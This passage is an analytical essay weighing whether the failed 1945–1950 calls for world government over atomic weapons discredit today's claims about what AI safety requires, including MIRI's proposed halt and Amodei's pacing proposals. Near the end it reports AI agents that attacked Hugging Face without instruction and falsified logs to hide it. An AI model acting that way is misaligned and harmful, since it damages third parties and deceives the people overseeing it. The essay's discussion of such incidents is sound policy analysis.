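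Morgenthau argued that lasting safety requires states to give up their nuclear weapons, and that they will not do so without a world state to enforce disarmament. Waltz and other defenders of deterrence reject the first claim. Oelrich accepted something like it but thought states could disarm without a world state.

The next decade did not help Morgenthau's case, because both superpowers built their second-strike forces. Craig himself writes that after the Cuban missile crisis they found the resulting standoff, known as mutual assured destruction, an easier way to avoid nuclear war than founding a world state.

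### Craig's case for a monopoly of force

Craig takes his definition of a world state from Alexander Wendt, a political scientist who thinks such a state is inevitable. Wendt's world state has a monopoly of force that the nations of the world regard as legitimate, can make and enforce law over all of them, and can act as a single agent. An empire founded by the kind of war Russell considered might have had the force and the law, but the nations it conquered would hardly have thought it legitimate.

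Wendt expects a world state because weaker societies want others to recognize their independence and cannot trust a looser system to protect them from strong states. He thinks future wars will help bring it about. Lewis-Jones asks whether a world state would form in time to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. This is a serious problem for Wendt's theory, because a nuclear war might destroy too much for the process to continue.

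Craig relies only on the monopoly of force. If some countries kept their nuclear weapons, a world authority could not make them obey without risking nuclear war, so sooner or later one of them would defy it, and the authority would have to fight or give way. If all countries agreed to disarm under a weaker agency, the fear of hidden bombs would keep them from going through with it, as he thinks it did in 1946. He concludes that one body must hold all the nuclear weapons and be able to stop anyone from building more.

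He wants a permanent solution and does not think deterrence can provide one. In the 2008 essay he quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who wrote that deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan". That timespan is roughly the time until the sun dies, which is further ahead than most campaigners of 1945 looked.

### Deudney's alternative to a world state

Deudney calls the family of views that includes Craig's "nuclear one-worldism." Its proponents think nuclear weapons have changed the human situation so much that survival requires an equally deep change in world politics. Deudney writes that nearly all the early one-worldists wanted a world state, but that none of their proposed checks and balances seemed strong enough to keep it from becoming a tyranny. He wants to avoid that problem by not building a world state.

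Under his plan, states would first count all their fissile material, stop making plutonium and enrich less uranium. They would then dismantle every deployed nuclear weapon, but each would keep the means to build new ones at remote, heavily protected sites. These sites would be alike in every country, and the members would monitor one another's. A government that wanted to use a nuclear weapon would first have to make one, which would give everyone time to react.

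States would also open their weapons laboratories, as Bohr had proposed, and change their constitutions so that no single leader could order nuclear use. Courts could try leaders who broke the rules. No central body would have more than minimal armed force, and members could withdraw.

Craig had objected to earlier versions of this idea. He asked who would run the new order, and answered that only the United States had the power to establish it. Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry had also called for an American-led expansion of liberal democracy. In Craig's view, China and Russia would refuse to join such an order, and its members would have to stay armed against them, much as they are now. Waiting for China and Russia to become liberal would make little sense if the danger is urgent. Craig also thought that any agency able to find a few hidden bombs would need so much power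 that it would become the kind of state Deudney wants to avoid.

Deudney's 2024 chapter contains most of what he would need to answer these objections, though it does not address them one by one. If the central body does not hold decisive force, it matters much less who runs it. Russia would not have to trust American officials, because it could inspect American sites and would keep its own means of rebuilding. A few hidden bombs would also be less useful to a country that cheated if its victims could soon make their own, so imperfect inspection would be more tolerable than it was to the American Joint Chiefs in 1946.

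The parties don't all have to be liberal, either. Gorbachev led a one-party state when he embraced a one-worldist view of nuclear danger and negotiated far-reaching arms reductions with Reagan. Both plans require compromise from the great powers, but Craig's requires more. Lewis-Jones quotes Deudney's 2019 argument that states are far more likely to accept verified reductions than to give a world body decisive military power.

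This is a good answer to Craig's question about who would be in charge, but it is less reassuring about a crisis. Two hostile states racing to rebuild their weapons would each want to finish first, and the winner might strike before the other was ready. The protected sites would reduce this temptation only if they could survive the first few bombs. Washington, Moscow and Beijing might find open weapons laboratories and trials of heads of state as hard to accept as a world army. Craig is right that the plan would not end the danger for good, since members could leave.

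### The six premises in hindsight

The campaigners were right that the United States could not keep the method of making atomic bombs to itself. Eight other countries have nuclear weapons today, and Oelrich noted that even a country with middling technology could build a bomb, given time.

They were also right about defence, at least against a large attack. Craig pointed out in a 2008 essay that an attacker can overcome missile defences fairly cheaply with decoys, jamming or simply more missiles. In June 2025 Israel and the United States shot down most of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel, but dozens got through, which would have been enough to destroy the country if they had carried nuclear warheads.

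Not every state able to build the bomb will do so. The five permanent members of the Security Council all had one by 1964, but Deudney notes that many other countries could build one with reasonable effort and have chosen not to. South Africa dismantled the six it had made. This restraint does not refute the campaigners' argument, since two hostile nuclear powers are enough for a ruinous war. But it has probably made the world safer, because nine nuclear powers form 36 pairs that might fight each other, and twenty would form 190.

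The premise that armed sovereign states eventually fight has held up better than people often assume, even among nuclear powers. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999 and exchanged missile strikes in May 2025. None of these conflicts became nuclear. The campaigners generally assumed, without saying so, that a war between atomic powers would be atomic, and the record counts against that assumption more than against the premise. But these wars were all limited, and nobody knows whether two nuclear powers could fight a full-scale war without using nuclear weapons.

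The campaigners were probably right that an atomic war would be ruinous, though this is truer of later arsenals than of those of the 1940s. Cousins had predicted extinction without saying how it would happen, and scientists later found two possible ways. In the 1970s they realized that nuclear explosions could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1980s they calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Its severity depends heavily on how much smoke rises high enough to stay in the air for years. A large war would almost certainly wreck the countries that fought it, but nobody can say with confidence whether it would kill everyone.

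The remaining premise was that only an authority above states could stop them from fighting. This has been false since 1945, since the great powers have not fought an atomic war even though no such authority has existed. Whether it is false over longer periods depends on what "survive" means.

### Ten years, a lifetime or indefinitely

Russell had predicted nuclear ruin within a few years unless a world government was formed. Einstein had set no date, so the same historical record can refute Russell's claim without refuting Einstein's.

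| What the claim means | What would refute it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization cannot last ten years without world government | Ten years of rivalry between atomic powers without ruin | False since August 1959 |
| It cannot last a lifetime | About eighty such years | False counting from Hiroshima (81 years), nearly so counting from the first Soviet test (77) |
| It cannot last indefinitely | No period of peace, however long | Open |

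The weaker version of the claim, about international control, fares the same way, because governments did not adopt that either.

The claim that nuclear ruin would come within ten years or a lifetime without world government is refuted even if the world survived by luck. Similarly, someone who runs across a motorway blindfolded and lives has disproved the claim that nobody can survive it, even if the attempt was reckless.

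Luck does matter for the more moderate claim that survival without world government was unlikely. The decades without a nuclear war all but rule out an annual hazard of 10 per cent, so people who expected one within a decade or so almost certainly overestimated the danger. But those decades are only weak evidence against a hazard of 1 per cent, so a campaigner who thought the world was taking a terrible risk may have been right.

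Defenders can save the strong claim by saying it was always about the indefinite future. Einstein could fairly say this about his own prediction. But the campaign demanded immediate action, which it could do because most people believed the danger was near. If ruin may be centuries away, there is time to try other arrangements, and the risk that a world government would become a tyranny weighs more heavily against it.

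### The substitutes in 2025 and 2026

Among the substitutes for world government, arms control has recently done worst.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed inspections to verify compliance, according to *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, an article on the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet. Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no answer. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains that the United States did not want to limit its forces while China was enlarging its own.

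Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein's arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If there was such a deal, it did not lead to a lasting one. Kommersant writes that for the first time since the 1970s the two countries have no arms control treaties, no tacit understandings and no talks on new ones. They still have a few older agreements meant to prevent accidental war, including one from 1971, but these do not limit weapons.

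Some arsenals are growing. China now has more than 600 warheads, though the United States and Russia still have over 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. France, which has nearly 300, announced in March 2026 that it would build more and stop publishing how many it has. Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) also cites an NBC report that the Pentagon was studying a strategy with a larger role for short-range nuclear weapons. In 2024 Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons to include some attacks by non-nuclear states backed by a nuclear power.

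The leaders of the United States, China and Russia discussed these problems at Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while wars continued in Ukraine and Iran. Analysts expected no major agreements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), and Kang reports that none on nuclear arms followed. The three governments promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Xi proposed a system for communicating in a crisis. China still wants the other two to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits.

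Critics see the end of the treaties as a failure of arms control. Deudney blames the governments that abandoned them, and points out that the United States withdrew from several important ones. He has a point, because the treaties reduced the danger while they were in force. But an arrangement that governments must keep renewing lasts only as long as they want it to, and his plan would also let members leave.

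The loss of the treaties is weaker evidence that deterrence is failing. No treaty capped American and Soviet nuclear forces from 1949 to 1972 either, and there was no nuclear war, although the Cuban missile crisis happened in those years. Deterrence does not stop working after a set time, but it may be harder to keep stable among three large powers than between two. If each wants as many warheads as the other two combined, the three cannot all be satisfied. Brodie would have answered that none of them needs that many, so long as enough would survive an attack to retaliate.

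New weapons could make survival less certain. Lewis-Jones cites research on the danger that non-nuclear attacks on a country's nuclear forces or command systems could set off a nuclear war. He also describes a war game, run by two American institutions, about a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan. Three of its 15 runs ended in a large nuclear exchange that would have killed hundreds of millions of people. The game is a warning about how such a war might escalate, but its results do not give the probability of a nuclear war, because the players did not have to fear for their own families and the game began with a war that has not happened.

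The norm against using nuclear weapons has held so far. Russia has fought in Ukraine since 2022, with heavy losses throughout and serious defeats in the first year. It has threatened to use nuclear weapons but has not used them. Fear of NATO's response may explain this as well as the norm does. Together, the events of 2025 and 2026 count against the hope that the annual risk of nuclear war is steadily falling, but they do not show that it has returned to its 1962 level.

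### What could refute the indefinite claim

If the claim sets no deadline, a defender can say that the war is still to come, however long peace lasts. A nuclear war would support the claim but not prove it, because a world government might have collapsed into the same war.

Craig's own solution, a world state, might also fail to meet the demand for permanent safety. It could split in a civil war, with each side seizing part of its nuclear arsenal. The American union, which world federalists often took as their model, lasted 72 years from 1789 before its civil war. If a world state had even a small, constant yearly chance of ending that way, ruin would eventually be as certain under it as under deterrence. A world state might still be much safer, but nobody has the evidence to settle which arrangement has the lower yearly risk.

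Evidence can still bear indirectly on the indefinite claim. Indefinite survival requires an annual hazard that keeps falling, so one can look for causes that would make it fall. One would be a technical discovery that made nuclear weapons useless, though none is in sight. Another would be sovereign nuclear powers that disarmed under mutual inspection and stayed disarmed through changes of government, a serious crisis and at least one discovered violation. This would come close to refuting Craig's view that only a monopoly of force can make disarmament last.

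Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals with secret nuclear programmes, set a small precedent in 1991 by creating a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. The agency still operates. However, neither country had built a bomb, and they had much less to fear from each other than the United States and Russia do.

If states founded a world government, they could no longer test whether one was necessary to prevent nuclear ruin. Peace under that government would be what Einstein predicted, but Waltz and Mueller could say that there would have been peace without it.

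## AI success lists and the argument from 1945

Some people who worry about advanced AI have listed what has to happen for it to turn out well. These AI success lists can include scientific discoveries, careful behaviour by companies and agreements between governments, and some of the political items resemble what the campaigners of 1945 demanded. The claims vary widely in strength. A condition may be described as strictly necessary for survival, or only as making disaster less likely, in which case people might survive without it.

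Nearly all of them use three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at every kind of mental work, and artificial superintelligence would far surpass them. Alignment means getting such a system to pursue what people actually want.

### Lists that come close to claiming necessity

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. In 2022 he wrote that "a lot of things need to go right" if humanity is to survive, and put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 per cent. Some of his conditions concern the state of the world. There has to be a way of using early AGI that keeps anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organization has to know of it, adopt it and have time to carry it out. Other conditions are technical, and require researchers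 to foresee and solve every lethal problem, often without a real AGI to study. The rest concern the organization that gets there first, which has to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure and keep its technology from leaking.

Soares wrote "need" throughout, but he called the list a toy model and said some items could substitute for others. For example, good enough technical solutions might make worldwide coordination unnecessary. He was therefore claiming that survival requires most of the items on a list like this one, but not necessarily all of them.

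He made a stricter claim in 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the book's thesis that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. If so, survival requires that nobody build one until methods and understanding are much better. Survival so far does not count against this claim, which is about what would happen after someone built a superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposed agreement makes the milder claim that "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

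Scher and his co-authors, who work at MIRI, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. Governments would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Inspectors would locate the specialized chips needed for training and monitor every cluster worth more than about $500,000. Barnard and colleagues also built their 1946 plan around a scarce physical material that inspectors could track.

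The MIRI group would also restrict some research, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer would need less than half of one per cent of the original computing, and inspectors would have to look for far smaller clusters.

Scher and colleagues call preventing superintelligence until the risks are under control "the only acceptable solution", and they describe the parts of their plan as "necessary to a successful plan". But one of their main arguments does not depend on a halt being necessary for survival. They write that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. If that were the chance without a halt, humanity would still have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and a halt would be necessary only to keep the risk acceptably low.

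The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closest to the claim of 1945 in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), a paper about dangerous technology in general. The hypothesis, as quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semianarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no mechanism reliably solves global problems when vital national interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

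"Extremely likely" is slightly weaker than certain, and Bostrom did not insist on a world government as such. He thought it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, but showing that it is true was not his main aim. He illustrated it with an imaginary history in which anyone could easily make a nuclear weapon. "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard", he wrote. Nielsen notes that the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, which few organizations other than governments could have paid.

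Nielsen calls a rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that civilization is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He thinks the truth could lie anywhere between the two views.

### Proposals to slow down

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced, or "frontier", AI. In September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which was speeding up development. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test, although nobody had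 asked them to.

Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote "must", but he claimed only that an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could "greatly reduce the risk". He also said that pacing does not mean halting.

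Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought people could make the risks very small with the right choices, and suggested five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. MIRI considers a halt the only acceptable course, so it and Amodei cannot both be right about what a good outcome requires. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best practice Anthropic has in mind "woefully inadequate".

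The employees of AI companies who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, claimed less than any of these writers. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. One early copy of the letter had 1,171 signatures, and the total soon passed 1,200, including Amodei's. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague".

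The letter was deliberately vague so that, as Mowshowitz explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, people could sign if they wanted to be ready to slow AI down, whether or not they thought the time had come. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

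The claims compare as follows.

| Who | What they ask for | How strong the claim is |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Nobody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods | Strictly necessary for human survival |
| Bostrom, 2019 | Much stronger policing or global governance | Almost necessary if the hypothesis is true, which he leaves open |
| Soares, 2022 | A long list of technical, organizational and political conditions | Most of them necessary, but some can replace others |
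| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | A worldwide halt, perhaps for decades | Necessary for an acceptable level of risk |
| Amodei, 2026 | Slower progress, outside evaluators, coordination | Would greatly reduce the risk |
| Employees' letter, 2026 | Tools for slowing AI down | Possibly needed later |

The political items were meeting familiar resistance. Amodei wanted any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The Soviet scientists who answered Einstein in 1947 had said much the same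 about world government. Washington and Beijing did agree that September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step about as modest as the hotline of 1963.

### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have a literature of their own. Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), she ran keyword searches of academic databases and the web, read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the works she selected. She sorted them by the problem they address:

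- how societies first tried to control a transformative technology, mostly in the 1940s
- rivalry between states, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the favourite model
- safety regulation within one country, such as the licensing of nuclear power plants

Hatz argues that most of these works do not depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear weapons, in reply to the frequent objection that the two are too different for such comparisons to help. Some works borrow concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would hold back from seizing a lead in superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their AI projects. Others draw warnings from failure. One concludes from the Baruch Plan that a proposal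 which locks in one country's advantage will not look fair to its rivals, a lesson that fits the Chinese reaction to Amodei. Others use the boldness of the 1940s to make drastic proposals for AI respectable again.

According to Hatz, researchers who study the failure of the Baruch Plan ask why governments rejected it and how a plan for AI might do better. One could also ask whether the Baruch Plan's failure mattered as much as its supporters had expected. Hatz's review is a poor guide to how often people ask this, because she left out works that make no recommendation for governing AI or reducing its risks. Her criteria would have excluded a work that argued only that warnings about AI deserve less belief.

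Hatz repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's caution that nuclear history is a single case. The caution applies to sceptics who look to that history for reassurance as much as to people who look to it for a plan.

### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could use the campaign of 1945–1950 against AI success lists in this way:

1. Many eminent people, including some who had built the bomb, said that civilization could not survive atomic weapons without world government or, at least, international control.
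2. Governments adopted neither.
3. Civilization has survived for 81 years.
4. So expertise and sincere alarm did not make these people good judges of which political conditions survival required.
5. Some AI success lists contain claims of the same kind, made by similar people.
6. Those claims therefore deserve less credence than their authors' standing would otherwise earn them.

The first three premises are true, and the conclusion is only that a reader who was inclined to believe Soares or Bostrom mainly because of who they are should believe them somewhat less. It doesn't imply that AI is safe or that any item on a list is unnecessary.

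Most of the difficulty is in the fifth premise. The scientists of 1945 were right about the technical matters they knew best, but wrong about how governments would behave once several of them had the bomb. So the argument from 1945 bears on the claim that only a worldwide halt can keep people safe from superintelligence. It bears much less on whether a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, because that question is mainly about machines. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to most of Soares's technical conditions.

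The argument from 1945 also has little force against people who never claimed that their proposals were necessary for survival. Surviving without a measure is not evidence that the measure would not have helped. International control might have greatly lowered the yearly risk of nuclear war, even though civilization has so far survived without it. Amodei and the employees claim no more than that for their own proposals.

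### The list-makers' reply

Someone who believes in a strict condition can start with observer selection, since every prediction of human extinction that survivors can look back on has to be a false alarm. This is a fair defense of Yudkowsky and Soares, but a weaker one of the 1945–1950 campaign, because a nuclear war then would have left most of humanity alive.

The list-makers have a better reply. The campaigners were wrong because there was a substitute for world government, which Viner and Brodie had described by early 1946. A sceptic about AI should likewise be able to say what will replace the missing condition, not just that experts have been wrong before.

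Scher and colleagues considered substitutes for worldwide enforcement and judged them inadequate. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Better defences would help, but AI may make some weapons much easier to use than to stop, and defenders could lose badly while still catching up.

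Scher and colleagues also considered having early AGI systems do the alignment research. These systems might not be able to solve the problem, or might not be trustworthy enough to try. Yet they concede that this approach "might work" with a detailed plan and far more caution than the field shows today.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, argues that a partial success like the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not be enough for superintelligence. That treaty did not stop four countries outside it from having the bomb, and the paper argues that the world could not risk even one such failure with superintelligence.

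These arguments have merit, and the sceptic has to answer each of them. But ruling out the known alternatives does not rule out one that nobody has thought of. In 1945, for example, hardly anyone was counting on a taboo against using the bomb. A reader of an AI success list should therefore allow for unknown substitutes, and can work out how much difference that makes.

### Seven conditions at 70 per cent

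The list below is a shortened version of Soares's. The substitutes are examples, some of them taken from the other proposals, and the probabilities are invented to make the calculation easy to follow.

| Condition | Possible substitute |
|---|---|
| There is a way to use early AGI that prevents catastrophe | None assumed |
| A leading organization knows of it and adopts it | None assumed |
| That organization is far enough ahead to have time | Its rivals agree to slow down |
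| Researchers foresee the lethal problems | None assumed |
| They solve them | None assumed |
| The organization can tell a real solution from a false one | Outside evaluators check its work |
| Nobody leaks or steals the technology | Governments keep the necessary chips from everyone else |

If each of the seven conditions has a 70 per cent chance of being met, all are necessary, and they are independent, the chance of a good outcome is 0.7⁷, or about 8 per cent. Long lists are so alarming because a good outcome looks nearly hopeless even when each condition looks more likely than not to be met.

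Suppose that when one of the three conditions with a substitute fails, the substitute works half the time. The chance that either the condition is met or its substitute works is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85 per cent, up from 70 per cent. The chance of a good outcome nearly doubles, to 0.7⁴ × 0.85³, or about 15 per cent, but disaster is still much more likely than not. Even if all seven conditions had substitutes this good, the chance would be only 32 per cent. A sceptic who thinks the lists are too gloomy has to argue that better substitutes exist or dispute the 70 per cent. If each condition had a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of a good outcome would be 48 per cent without any substitutes.

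### What independence hides

All these figures depend on the conditions being independent, which is unlikely. A world that can solve alignment is probably also better at keeping secrets and spotting false solutions.

Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent, which gives each condition a 95 per cent chance, or incompetent, which gives each a 45 per cent chance. Each condition still has a 70 per cent chance on average, but the chance of meeting all seven is now about 35 per cent, more than four times the first answer, even without substitutes. If the conditions were always met or missed together, that chance would be 70 per cent.

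Soares anticipated this objection. He agreed that the conditions are correlated and that multiplying separate probabilities gives too low an answer. But he saw little hope in this, because governments' handling of the COVID-19 pandemic had already convinced him that humanity is incompetent. Correlation raises the estimate only for people who are still unsure about that. In the example, someone who is sure that humanity is incompetent should put the chance of meeting all seven conditions at 0.45⁷, or less than half of one per cent.

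Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies may reduce some risks while making a dangerous concentration of power more likely. If two independent conditions each have a 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting both is 49 per cent. If meeting one makes the other harder, that chance can fall as low as 40 per cent.

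The substitutes may also be more likely to fail when the conditions they replace fail. Deterrence did not need the trust that the talks on international control had lacked, because each government could build its own force. An agreement among rivals to slow down is a less reliable substitute for a long lead, because the race that shortened the lead would also make the agreement hard to reach. If all three substitutes failed whenever the conditions they replace did, the 15 per cent would fall back to 8 per cent.

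Finally, the whole list may be mistaken, as the campaigners' was. If there is one chance in five that the list-makers have misunderstood the problem, and a good outcome is 90 per cent likely in that case, the overall chance of a good outcome rises from 8 per cent to about 25 per cent. Nearly three quarters of that chance comes from the possibility that the list is wrong. Soares also counted the chance that his model was "way off-base" among his few remaining sources of hope.

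## How far the nuclear case carries over to AI

The campaigners of 1945–1950 were wrong about what survival required, at least for their own lifetimes. Their error is a reason to doubt similar claims about AI, but it is only one case. How much it should count depends on what else we know about such claims and on whether what kept the nuclear peace could also work for AI.

### What one false claim is worth

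The campaigners claimed that civilization could not survive a certain danger unless states adopted a particular arrangement. Someone who has no idea what share of claims of this kind are true might treat every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. After learning of *t* true claims and *f* false ones, that person should expect a share of (*t* + 1) / (*t* + *f* + 2). A single false claim lowers the expected share from 50 per cent to one third.

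The campaigners' claim may still be true in one sense, because nobody yet knows whether civilization can last indefinitely without world government. Suppose the claim has a 70 per cent chance of being false. The expected share is 33 per cent if it is false and 67 per cent if it is true, so the weighted average is about 43 per cent.

A person with more experience should change their estimate less. Someone who had already examined nine true claims and nine false ones would lower it from 50 per cent to 48.

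These figures are also only a starting point for judging a particular claim about AI. Suppose the detailed arguments for a worldwide halt are four times as likely to look this good if a halt is necessary than if it isn't. A reader who started at 50 per cent should then end at 80, and one who started at 33 per cent should end at 67, so the nuclear case makes a noticeable difference but doesn't outweigh good arguments.

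### Bombers, the ozone layer and the choice of cases

More cases would be a better guide than one, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best comparison may be the interwar attempt to put aviation under international control. The title of Zaidi's 2011 history of that attempt quotes the claim that aviation "will either destroy or save our civilization".

Between the world wars, many people expected bombers to wreck whole cities soon after a war began. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told the House of Commons that the bomber would always get through, and that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Abolishing air forces did not seem enough, because a country could turn its airliners into bombers, much as it could later use a power reactor to make plutonium. Some reformers therefore wanted an international body to run civil aviation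 and an international air force to keep the peace. France proposed measures of both kinds at the Geneva disarmament conference in 1932, but the conference failed.

Bombing in the Second World War was terrible but less destructive than people had feared. In 1937 British planners expected 600,000 deaths in Britain in the first sixty days, but bombing killed about 60,000 civilians there in the whole war. It killed far more people in Germany and Japan, yet civilization survived in both countries. In 1944 Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international authority own the main air routes. Governments instead created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards and leaves the airlines to states and companies.

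The claim about aviation was therefore also false, but its proponents had misjudged how much damage a war would do, while the campaigners of 1945 misjudged whether the great powers would fight. If the two claims were independent, their failure would lower the expected share of such claims that are true from 50 to 25 per cent. But the argument for controlling the bomb drew heavily on the argument for controlling the bomber, so the aviation case adds less evidence than an independent one would.

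In the ozone treaty, governments did what scientists asked. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed at Montreal in 1987 to cut production and later agreed to end it, and every member of the United Nations joined the treaty. A group led by Paul Newman of NASA calculated in 2009 that if production had kept growing, about two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

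It is harder to say whether the treaty was strictly necessary. The United States had banned most of these spray cans in 1978, and national laws and new chemicals might have solved much of the problem without a treaty. Nobody can test this, because governments did sign one. The treaty does show that states can agree to give up a profitable technology. But a country that secretly built a superintelligence might hope to gain far more than the cheap refrigerant a country could get by cheating on this treaty.

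Some warnings also came true. In September 1919 President Woodrow Wilson predicted another world war within a generation unless the nations agreed on a way to prevent it. The United States stayed out of the League of Nations, and the war began twenty years later.

| Warning | Did governments do what it demanded? | What followed | Bearing on necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson on another world war, 1919 | Only in part | World war | Supports it, but a stronger League might have failed too |
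| Bombers, 1920s and 1930s | No | War, but civilization survived | Counts against it |
| Atomic bombs, 1945–1950 | No | No nuclear war so far | Counts against it, except over an indefinite period |
| Ozone layer, from 1974 | Yes | Recovery began | Leaves it untested |

We can learn that a condition was unnecessary only when the demand for it was refused, so a collection of famous false alarms will contain refused demands and no successful treaties. It will also lack total catastrophes, since they would have left nobody to record them. Supporters of a treaty can make the opposite mistake by choosing the ozone case and leaving out the bombers. Based on the two false claims and Wilson's true one, the expected share of true claims is 40 per cent, but a different choice of cases would give a different figure.

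Searching for a false claim can also mislead. If a sceptic looks through ten claims and reports that at least one was false, the expected share of true claims falls only from 50 to 46 per cent, because ten claims would probably include a false one even if most were true. The one-third figure is right only for someone who picked the case without knowing how it ended, and people usually bring up the campaign of 1945–1950 because they already know the outcome.

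Zaidi and Dafoe recommend relying less on the outcome of a single case and more on the events that led to it, such as how leaders responded to information and chose their strategies. For AI, that means asking whether what prevented a nuclear war has a counterpart in AI.

### Six differences

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe listed differences between AI and nuclear technology. Some make AI harder to manage without a binding agreement, and others affect how hard such an agreement would be to reach.

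A nuclear weapon has no aims. Deterrence and the norm against nuclear use work because people can be frightened or ashamed, and an AI system that pursues a goal nobody gave it might be neither. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect AI accidents to be harder to manage than nuclear ones because AI, unlike bombs and power plants, is a complex system that adapts. These differences are the most serious reason to doubt that the nuclear outcome is reassuring about superintelligence. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, takes a calmer view in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He calls AI an engineering system that people have built, and points out that civil aviation has kept innovating under strict safety rules. But engineers wrote many of those rules after studying crashes, which is impossible if the first serious AI accident leaves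 nobody able to study it.

Retaliation requires an identifiable attacker. Radar and satellites can usually show where a missile came from, but an intrusion by an AI agent may be an attack by a government or a criminal, or an accident at a company. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The political scientist Christopher LaRoche wrote in November 2026 that it is unclear how the Chinese or American government could assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack if such agents got into sensitive systems in either country, in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This uncertainty weakens deterrence and raises the risk of retaliation against the wrong country.

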